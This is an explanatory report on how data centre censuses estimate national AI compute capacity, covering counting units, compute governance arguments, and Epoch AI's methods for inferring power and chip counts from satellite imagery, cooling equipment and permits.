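# Measuring national AI compute capacity with data centre censuses

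## What a data centre census is and which government decisions use it

A data centre census is a systematic list of the data centres in a country, or of a defined class of them, with the location, size and status of each. The censuses that matter for AI policy cover the sites that supply AI compute, which is the calculating capacity of chips specialised for training and running AI models. Adding up the capacity of a country's sites gives an estimate of national AI compute. Governments use this estimate for several purposes. One of the newest is compute governance, which means regulating AI by measuring, restricting or attaching conditions to the hardware it needs.

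Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an open census of data centres worldwide, though most of its sites are in the United States. It listed 99 sites in late November 2026. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that the census's coverage, meaning the share of the world's AI compute it has found, was 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

### Inside an AI data centre

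The basic component is the accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Accelerators sit in servers, alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and the servers sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Air can't remove that much heat from the small space of an AI rack, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it.

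Electricity usually comes in from the grid at high voltage, and a substation on or near the site lowers it. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for the first few minutes and then diesel generators start. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data centre industry, estimated that 70 to 90% of the power reaches the computing hardware and that cooling takes 10 to 30%. The chillers, the row of generators and the substation all stand in the open, so someone with a satellite photograph can usually tell an AI data centre from a warehouse.

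### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

People give the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), often without saying whether they mean IT power or total facility power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Total facility power also includes the power for cooling, conversion losses and lighting. For Epoch AI's 99 sites, IT power is 15.7 GW and total facility power is 20.4 GW, about 30% more.

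Power usage effectiveness (PUE) links the two. It is the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment, so a site with no overhead would score 1.0. The standards body ISO (2026) reissued the international standard for PUE in January. In the 2026 industry survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the average was 1.52, or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. PUE is an average over time, but a site's power supply has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year. Epoch AI therefore uses a "peak PUE", which is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

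Megawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more calculation per watt, so the usual unit for computing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e). It is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. One H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second at its peak, and a chip twice as fast counts as 2 H100e.

Take a data centre with 20 MW of total facility power, full of H100s:

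- 20 MW ÷ 1.4 (peak PUE) = 14.3 MW of IT power.
- 14.3 MW ÷ 1.14 (Epoch AI's allowance for computing equipment other than the AI servers) = 12.5 MW for the AI servers.
- 12.5 MW ÷ 10.2 kW, the maximum draw of one eight-chip server in NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, = about 1,230 servers.
- 1,230 × 8 = about 9,800 chips, or 9,800 H100e.

Pilz and Heim estimate that a 20 MW site holds about 16,000 H100s. They divided the whole 20 MW by the server's power draw and called the result a simplified estimate. If the 20 MW refers to IT power instead, the estimate is about 13,800. All three figures assume the same chip and "20 MW", but the highest is 60% above the lowest.

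A data centre with more power than another can have less compute. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e of compute, while the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW and just over a million H100e.

### Why regulators look at hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the case for compute governance. It credits Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. The paper argues that compute matters because developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as they use more of it. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The paper also argues that governments can control compute, unlike datasets, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and nobody can recall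 once they are public. A chip is in one place at a time, and while one customer uses its capacity another cannot.

Sastry and colleagues break this second half into four properties. Compute is detectable, because large AI systems need thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can deny others access. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, because TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces. Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

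Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on what people do with AI, as governments have for most products, but doubt that these would be enough for the most severe risks if hardware were left unregulated. Some dangers could arise on the developer's premises before any release. A copy of a finished model also runs on fairly little hardware, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, and thieves could run a stolen one out of reach of the law. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes a very large installation. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium and cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling a dangerous technology through its inputs.

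AI data centres have grown larger and harder to build unnoticed since 2024, which strengthens the argument that they can be detected. That argument originally concerned AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. The largest site in Epoch AI's census, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has 1,246 MW of IT power and would have cost around $47 billion at Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt.

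The objections, many of which Sastry and colleagues raise themselves, mostly concern how useful a count is. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Some narrow models, such as those for military use, could be dangerous with very little compute. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and knowing where the AI chips are doesn't reveal what anyone runs on them. Controls also give people a reason to hide data centres, perhaps underground, or to spread training over many small sites. And a state that can monitor and ration computing could abuse that power, so Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing altogether. These objections seem strongest against treating national compute as a direct measure of national AI capability. They are weaker against the claim a census depends on, that a government can find out roughly how much hardware there is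 and who controls it.

### Decisions that need a national figure

At least five kinds of government decision depend on the number, and each calls for a somewhat different version of it.

- Enforcing rules on AI developers. The regulator needs to know how much AI compute stands on its own territory and which operators run it (an operator is the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud services from it, and it may not own the building or the chips). Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that states hosting the hardware are better placed to impose their rules than states whose laws must reach abroad. If the infrastructure is on your territory, Lehdonvirta told TIME, "then you can enforce compliance".
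- Judging export controls. A government that restricts chip sales to a rival, as the United States does with China, needs to know how much compute the rival has anyway, and from which generations of chip.
- Checking an international limit. Each party needs to know whether the others' totals are under the agreed ceiling, and how much the count could have missed. Sastry and colleagues suggest satellite imagery for this, with the warning that it may not separate AI hardware from the ordinary kind.
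- Planning public computing. A ministry deciding whether to buy a supercomputer or rent cloud time needs to know how much AI compute the country's researchers and firms can already reach, and how much they lack.
- Planning the grid. The grid operator needs to know how much total facility power will come into use, where, and in what year.

The grid question is urgent because AI data centres could need so much power. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US generation, but it would be 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Bad forecasts can raise household bills even if the data centres are never built. ITIF, an American think tank, explains in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that utilities in some regions pay power stations a reservation fee that depends on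 forecast demand.

The acceptable error also depends on the decision. A ministry deciding how large a public supercomputer to build can still use a total that is a third too low, but an inspector checking a treaty limit could miss a violation with the same error.

### From no data to partial counts

Hardly anyone could have supplied these figures in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, reported in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that no country had "sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for" its AI compute capacity. Many had published AI strategies without checking whether they had the machines to carry them out. Organisations that use AI were not much better informed. In the accompanying survey, 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity, 31% had no means of measuring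 it, and 20% didn't know whether they measured it.

The blueprint also explains why measuring national AI compute is hard. Data centres can run AI alongside other workloads, and machine learning accounted for less than 15% of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021. It isn't obvious whether compute counts as domestic when a foreign company owns it, or when a country's firms rent it from abroad. Cloud companies may regard their capacity as a trade secret. The OECD's experts also found no all-encompassing unit of AI compute. They and Sastry and colleagues, who claim that compute is easy to quantify, can both be right. Counting chips and reading their specifications is easy, but reducing memory, networking and speed to one number discards most of that information. The H100-equivalent, for example, keeps only peak speed.

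Researchers soon tried to fill the gap. The Tony Blair Institute published a benchmark of national compute capacity in 2023, which it describes as the first of its kind in its follow-up, *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024). The follow-up's headline measures, such as installed servers and the speed of the top 500 supercomputers, cover computing in general, not AI specifically. Lehdonvirta and colleagues used data from October 2023 to make the first academic count of cloud regions, the clusters of linked data centres that a cloud company offers to customers under one place name. The OECD has since based its own method on theirs, described in *The geography of AI compute*.

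Open satellite tracking of data centres began on 4 November 2025 with Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). At launch, the hub covered 13 American sites with a capacity of about 2.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), about 15% of the world total. Thirteen months later, its estimated coverage had tripled.

Progress on compulsory reporting has been less steady. A US executive order in October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union has a reporting scheme for data centres. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems, has published PUE values from the scheme for 2024.

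A national census has to follow roughly the same order whoever runs it. The census-takers first choose whether to count sites, cloud regions, megawatts or chips. They then find the sites and estimate how much each can compute. They exclude announced capacity, which is the size a company or government says a project will reach, and count only operating capacity, which means power, cooling and chips that are in place and running on the date of the count. Large sites open in phases, each a building or group of buildings that comes into use separately, so each phase needs its own date. The census-takers can usefully add up a national total only after these steps, and can then compare it with the number of chips manufacturers have sold. Where the law allows, officials can ask operators for figures that outsiders could only estimate. Repeating the count shows how fast the country is building. Regulators,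 treaty inspectors and grid planners can then use the total, which still contains the errors from earlier steps.

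## Choosing what to count: sites, cloud regions, megawatts or chips

Units that are easier to count are usually less closely related to AI compute. Anyone can look up how many data centres a commercial directory lists for a country, while most owners keep the number of their chips secret. Cloud regions, investment and megawatts fall in between. The choice of unit can change which country ranks first.

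### Buildings

Voronoi's *Charted* (2026), a post on a chart-sharing website, reported 4,423 data centres in the United States and 369 in China in June 2026, out of roughly 11,600 worldwide. It described the 12-to-1 ratio as an infrastructure gap that bears on which country leads in AI. The post credits a site called Data Explained, but the numbers probably come from Data Center Map, a commercial directory. An earlier version of the directory's country list has 11,102 entries, with 4,088 in the United States and 369 in China. By August 2026, according to 1440's *Explore a map of data centers worldwide*, the directory had over 12,250 entries, with over 4,500 in the United States and almost 400 in China. The June figures fit between the two. The country coverage doesn't match, though, since Voronoi's total covers 109 countries and the directory's list covers 174.

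Data centre operators use Data Center Map's directory to find customers, and they submit most of the entries themselves. *About our Data* explains that the directory mainly covers firms that rent out space or sell cloud services, plus some cryptocurrency miners and the biggest technology companies. It omits data centres that governments and ordinary companies run for themselves. A campus and each data centre on it have separate entries. Planned sites and land that a developer has bought but not built on are also listed. The company knows the power capacity of only 3,309 of the 9,529 entries in its published breakdown.

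The American figure almost certainly includes planned data centres. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), a summary of work at the Pew Research Center, reports a little over 3,000 operating data centres in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. The Chinese figure, by contrast, depends on who submits entries. Between two consecutive early versions of the list, the world total rose by 101 and China's rose by 79, from 187 to 266. China is unlikely to have opened 79 data centres while the rest of the world opened 22, so somebody probably added a batch of existing ones.

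Counts from Cloudscene, a rival directory, hardly change. Data Centre Solutions' *The United States counts 5,388 data centres* gives its counts as 5,388 for the United States and 449 for China, and Darmawan (2025), in *List of Countries with the Most Data Centers in the World*, dates the American number to 2024. Bett (2026), in *Countries that have the most data centres*, cites May 2026 figures of 5,427 and 449 from the data company Statista. If these belong to the same series, as the Chinese number suggests, then during the largest building boom the industry has had, the US count rose by only 39 and the Chinese count did not change.

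Even a complete directory would be a poor guide to AI, because most data centres run websites, company software and network equipment on general-purpose hardware. Epoch AI's census covers nearly half of the world's AI compute but has less than 1% as many sites as Data Center Map lists. The ranking also depends on the type of building. The market research firm ABI Research counted only colocation sites, where many customers rent space for their own servers, and its figures for 2024 put Asia-Pacific first with 1,970, followed by Europe with 1,640 and North America with 1,427. Accounting for size can also change the ranking. According to the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia, Ireland comes 28th in one world ranking with 55 data centres, but 18 of them are hyperscale, the very large sites that cloud companies use, and together the country's data centres strain its grid. Data Center Map lists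 127 data centres in Ireland, rather than 55.

### Cloud regions

Cloud companies publish their regions, since customers have to pick one, and list the chips available to rent in each. This makes regions easy to count by the same rules everywhere. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues searched the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and found 187 regions in 39 countries. They recorded whether each region offered any of five Nvidia GPUs: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100, which was then the newest, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to get round American export restrictions on China. No region offered the A800 or H800, but 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the other three.

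| | All regions | With any GPU | With V100s | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Rest of the world | 124 | 52 | 45 | 21 | 1 |

China's first place depends on treating all GPUs alike. Most of its GPU regions offered the V100, which was six years old, and only a third offered the A100. The United States had eight of the nine regions with H100s, and the Netherlands had the other. The OECD now classes the V100 among chips that can adapt or run a model but can't train one.

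The ranking also gives every region the same weight whatever its size. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call it a notable weakness that their method "does not consider how many GPUs of each type" a region has, or how large a cluster a customer can rent there. They interviewed ten experts, three of them at large cloud companies, to help fill this gap, but none would or could give a number. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, although Chinese regions might have extra V100s because those chips are slower. Lehdonvirta and colleagues concluded that counting the chips would probably widen the American lead. Later estimates of compute agree with this conclusion, but in 2023 it was based on the interviewees' impressions.

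Much AI hardware isn't in the public cloud. The LUMI supercomputer in Finland has 11,912 AMD GPUs, yet Finland appears in the census with one region and no GPUs. Meta's chips are missing because Meta ran them for itself. Google's TPUs are also missing, because the team left them out for logistical reasons. That omission would matter even more today, since *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts Google's share of the world's AI compute at roughly a quarter. As TIME pointed out, the absence of H100s from Chinese cloud regions doesn't mean that China had none. One interviewee thought that any smuggled chips would go to private clusters, where Nvidia was less likely to notice them.

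Lehdonvirta and colleagues designed the census to find out where a government could intervene in AI development on its own soil, and it works better for that purpose. They called the 17 countries with A100s or H100s the "Compute North", because such a country could make developers pass an audit before training there. The 13 countries with only older GPUs are the "Compute South", which could control what runs locally but little of what developers train. Everywhere else is a "Compute Desert". A yes-or-no record of chip types is nearly enough for this classification, although a region with only a handful of A100s puts its country in the North.

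*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, turned the census into an indicator for the OECD. It covers nine providers, which together receive over 70% of global public cloud spending, and classes each region by whether its accelerators suit training or only running finished models. In June 2025, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, applied the 2023 census method again and gave country results for nine providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these were the original six plus three European firms, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. They had 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had accelerators. In 24 of those countries, the hardware was good enough for training. The EU had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22.

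China thus went from first to third in under two years, but this is not evidence that it lost compute, because the list of providers had changed and cloud companies often change what they rent out. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a GPU region in 2023 and none in 2025. Some publications then mistook the regions for buildings, though a region can consist of several data centres, none of them especially powerful. Futurism's *Artificial Inequality* reported 28 "centers" in the EU, and a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald described them as the world's "most powerful data centres".

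The OECD has since automated the work. Its software queries seven providers, with Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave to follow, and counts availability zones, which are subdivisions of regions. It places each zone in one of four tiers according to the best chip on offer there, so a zone with one A100 is in the same tier as a zone with 10,000 of Nvidia's far newer B300s. The OECD calculates its percentages from each country's own zones, so a country whose only zone has a single A100 would have 100% of its zones in the top tier. The classification is also inconsistent in places, listing Google's TPU v3 in two tiers. The OECD acknowledges that the data don't show quantities, advises caution in comparing one version with another, and hopes to add energy use and data centre capacity.

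The number of regions also responds slowly to a building boom. Six large providers opened eight regions in 2024 and 15 in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and had an estimated 100,000 running by December. It added nothing to the region count because its owner, Oracle, isn't one of the nine providers counted. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) seems right to advise against treating a general cloud region as a large cluster of accelerators.

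### Investment value

Developers often announce their planned spending before they reveal anything about power or chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used investment value as a proxy for compute to compare 775 data centres outside the United States.

Announced investment is a fairly good stand-in for compute because computing equipment accounts for most of the capital cost of an AI data centre, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that its price is similar worldwide. Cheap land or labour therefore does little to distort a comparison between countries. But announcements don't always cover the same things. A landlord who puts up a building for a tenant may announce only the cost of the building, while a company that owns everything includes the chips, which cost far more. Prices can also rise without any change in compute. Phillips-Robins and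 colleagues consider a 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it, which would raise the price they pay for the same machines by 12%. A billion dollars should also buy more compute each year as chips improve, so adding up investments from different years isn't very meaningful.

### Megawatts

Power capacity is harder to find than a headline sum, but permits, grid applications and cooling equipment provide evidence of it, and measuring it gives large sites more weight than small ones. *National data centre development pipelines 2Q 2026* (Attwood, 2026) describes a commercial tracker with estimates of total and IT power for more than 95 countries in Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The tracker separates operating sites from announced ones.

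Such totals still mix AI with other data centre work. They also need to be labelled as capacity or consumption, because Epoch AI estimates that its AI sites consume on average only 60 to 80% of their capacity. Even among AI sites, ranking by megawatts can give the wrong order for compute, as with New Carlisle and Abilene. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's census, the Malaysian site DayOne Nusajaya was fifth by power but not among the top five by compute.

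### Chips and H100-equivalents

Some owners publish how many chips they have. Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, for example, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, as Prabhakar and colleagues report. But cloud companies rarely publish these figures, so a national count that relied on announcements would miss much of a country's computing capacity. A plain chip count also gives an older V100 the same weight as a newer H100. The count of cloud regions that ranked China first had the same flaw.

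H100-equivalents adjust for chip speed and are the closest of these units to AI compute, but they are also the hardest to obtain. Calculating them requires knowing the number and type of chips, or guessing both from the power supply. When they rest on a guess, a figure such as "818,000 H100e" looks more exact than it is. A national total in H100e also doesn't show how the chips are distributed. Training a very large model would be much easier in a country with 100,000 H100e on one campus than in a country with the same amount spread over 200 small sites.

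### Where a site ends and which sites belong

A census in any of these units needs rules for what to count. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 km, though there is no hard limit, and the buildings don't need a network connection between them. Epoch AI therefore counts a campus of eight data centres as one site, while Data Center Map could give it nine entries.

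Without the condition about a shared owner or operator, Epoch AI's rule of thumb would merge most existing American data centres into a few enormous clusters. Hatfield reports that 89% of them are within five miles (8 km) of another one. Some cases are unclear even with the condition. If one company owns three buildings in a row, each 8 km from the next, the two at the ends are 16 km apart, and the rule doesn't specify whether they belong to the same site.

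Deciding which sites count as AI sites is harder. Epoch AI's definition sets no minimum share of AI hardware, so read literally it would include a data centre with one rack of GPUs among thousands of ordinary servers. Counting that building's full power would inflate the total, but excluding the building would miss the rack. It is best to count only the power that feeds the accelerators, though outsiders seldom know that figure.

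A census also needs a minimum size, because nobody can check every server room in a country. The think tank ORF Middle East (2026) describes facilities above 10 MW of continuous load as hyperscale, and a census could use that figure as its cut-off. Laws that require operators to report have their own thresholds. The effect of the cut-off depends on the distance rule. Suppose a company runs five AI buildings of 9 MW each, 3 km apart. If the rule groups them into one site, the census gains 45 MW. If it treats them as five sites, each falls below the 10 MW minimum and the census gains nothing. With no minimum, the grouping would change the number of sites but not the megawatts. A country with many mid-sized buildings could therefore lose a large part of its total because of how the census groups them.

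### One country in three units

Take an invented country, Ardenia, and two neighbours.

- Ardenia has 60 data centres with 300 MW of IT power. They mostly serve websites and company software, and only 30 MW goes to AI. That part holds 30,000 old accelerators, each worth 0.3 H100e, which makes 9,000 H100e.
- Belmark has 12 larger data centres with 400 MW, of which 50 MW goes to AI. It has 34,000 H100s, which is 34,000 H100e by definition.
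- Corvia has two data centres with 150 MW, all of it for AI. They hold 75,000 new accelerators, each worth 2.5 H100e, which makes 187,500 H100e.

| | Data centres | IT power | AI compute | Ardenia's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardenia | 60 | 300 MW | 9,000 H100e | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| Belmark | 12 | 400 MW | 34,000 H100e | |
| Corvia | 2 | 150 MW | 187,500 H100e | |

Ardenia ranks first by number of data centres, second by megawatts and last by compute. These rankings differ mostly because the first two counts include ordinary servers. Counting only the megawatts used for AI would give 30, 50 and 150, which puts the countries in the same order as compute. The gaps would still be wrong, because Corvia has five times Ardenia's AI power but 21 times its compute in H100e.

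The ranking of real countries also changes with what is counted. The table below compares the three largest holders of AI compute. The entries for the 27 EU members are totals from the earlier version of Data Center Map's list. The shares of compute come from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by a Japanese bank, which credits Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve.

| | United States | China | EU |
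|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in Data Center Map | 4,088 | 369 | 2,463 |
| Cloud regions with accelerators, 2025 | 26 | 22 | 27 |
| Share of the world's AI compute | 75% | 15% | under 5% |

The EU ranks first by cloud regions, second by directory entries and third by compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the same shares for the United States and the EU, and add that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. They know of no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Yet those countries together had eight GPU-equipped cloud regions in 2023, and Data Center Map lists 576 data centres there.

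The coarser units still have their uses. A grid operator should count the megawatts of every large data centre, whether or not it runs AI. A regulator that wants to know whether the country has anything to inspect could reasonably start with cloud regions, which take very little effort to count. A total in H100e, however, doesn't show the generations of chip that matter for export controls. It is safest for a national census to record each site's location, operator, IT power and chip types separately, with a date for each, because officials can add these records up into a simpler count later but can't work out the chips from a count of buildings.

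## Finding a site and estimating how much computing it holds

A census-taker usually has to estimate a data centre's IT power and chips from outside. Epoch AI has published a procedure for doing this mostly from public sources. Its researchers find a site and collect satellite images, permits and company statements about it. They then estimate the site's IT power, usually from the cooling equipment, and use that figure to estimate its compute. An error at one step carries over into the next.

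### Finding sites

Most searches start with written sources. Epoch AI's researchers read company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. They already had Stargate Abilene on an earlier list of GPU clusters, and they first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

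News reports often give only a city or county, so the researchers scan the area in Google Earth and in pictures from Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free and frequent but have a resolution of only about ten metres. In Madison County, Mississippi, they spotted a large patch of freshly cleared land, zoomed in, and recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. If scanning fails, they use AI tools to search for documents such as permits, which often give the exact address.

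Finding a data centre from pictures alone is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by an imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's census, describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding sites, because the buildings can look generic and a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. The Mississippi discovery is consistent with this, since a newspaper had already narrowed the search to a small area. A census will therefore probably miss more data centres in countries where the press reports little and local governments don't put permits online.

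Small sites are also easy to miss. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Analysts can still identify much smaller sites in satellite images if they know where to look. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to verify international AI agreements, puts the practical limit at about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e releases roughly 10 MW of heat through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Below the limit this equipment isn't economic, so sites use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images missed four sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

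If a census misses sites below a fixed number of megawatts, the amount of compute it misses can grow as chips improve. A site with 10 MW of IT power holds about 6,900 H100e if it is filled with H100s, and would hold nearly 12,000 with the mix of chips at Colossus 2.

### Recognising a data centre from above

The main building of a large data centre is usually the biggest in the area, with a flat, pale roof, but so is many a warehouse. If the only things around its edges are trucks and loading bays, the Federation of American Scientists suggests, it probably is a warehouse. The equipment outside is more distinctive:

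- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, in rows around the building or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large fans, several feet across. Air-cooled chillers have many small ones.
- Backup generators are thin rectangles in a regular row along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. They have no fans on top, so an analyst can tell them from chillers.
- A substation in the United States looks like a grey slab with boxes, metal frames and cables on it. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building of its own.

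An analyst needs images with pixels no more than 50 cm across to identify most of these features, and 30 cm or less to count the fans on a chiller. Even then, the equipment may belong to someone else, because a substation beside a data centre can serve its neighbours.

Substations can also provide a rough estimate of power. At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation. Satellite images showed another of about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW. The utility announced the same figure, although the first substation turned out to supply 142 MW.

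Permits provide some information that the images don't. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI can use it to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup to power the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity helps in estimating facility power. But some install far less, especially at the largest AI data centres. The permit application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Companies don't always build what their permits describe, though. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Colossus 1 had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35.

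Cooling is the best of these signs that a building runs AI. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The north zone had far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so the paper concluded that this zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out.

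Horinger also illustrates the risk of estimating power from floor area, as some researchers do when they have no better evidence. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) trained a model on data centres of known capacity and used it to predict the capacity of the rest from features that included floor area and climate. It found a strong correlation between area and power in the United States. But a model that relied on area would give Horinger's north zone about as much power per building as the other zones, although its cooling equipment suggests that it has much less.

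### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove it. The amount of heat a site can remove is therefore a guide to the amount of computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit are good predictors of its capacity. Two formulas then give the power:

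- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from power supplies and lighting. Suppose a site has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, a cooling overhead of 1.2 and a peak PUE of 1.4. Its IT power is 60 × 2 ÷ 1.2 = 100 MW, and its total facility power is 100 × 1.4 = 140 MW.

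*Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that an operator that reserves enough power for cooling in summer leaves some of that power idle for the rest of the year. The paper proposes installing more computers and getting through the hot hours by adjusting the cooling, drawing on batteries and changing the computing load. If operators do this, dividing a site's facility power by its peak PUE will underestimate its IT power.

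Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice the cooling model's estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors. They also estimate that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the site with 60 chillers, the true figure would then have an 80% chance of being between 71 and 140 MW.

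The closest match so far is at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or 211.7 MW by standard industry conversions, a difference of less than 1%. However, this confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building just 79 MW of IT power, far less than 210.5 MW divided by any ordinary cooling overhead. Spare towers may account for part of the gap, but an accurate estimate of cooling capacity was not enough on its own to determine IT power.

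Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air past dry coils and remove much less heat per fan. The researchers knew something was wrong because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might not have noticed an overestimate of only 50%.

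Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that estimates based on the site's cooling ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test, because almost any plausible figure would fall within that range. The 300 MW also matches the grid supply the utility agreed to provide, so it may leave out power from the site's gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power alone.

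Colossus 2 was a better test. A securities filing by its parent company, SpaceX, lists three batches of chips totalling at least 830 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets as the power of the AI servers. Other computing equipment brings the total IT power to 946 MW in June 2026. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, both within about 10% of the total based on the filing.

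### From megawatts to chips

If an owner reveals how many chips it has, Epoch AI calculates the IT power from them, and trusts the result more than an estimate from cooling. Usually it has to go the other way:

- Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = total 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the maximum draw of the accelerator alone. The server overhead adds the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead of 1.14 adds the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch AI takes the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets, but for other companies' chips it uses a combined overhead of 1.74, which it calculated from an Nvidia server. It therefore assumes that servers with Google, Amazon and Huawei chips divide up power much as Nvidia's do.

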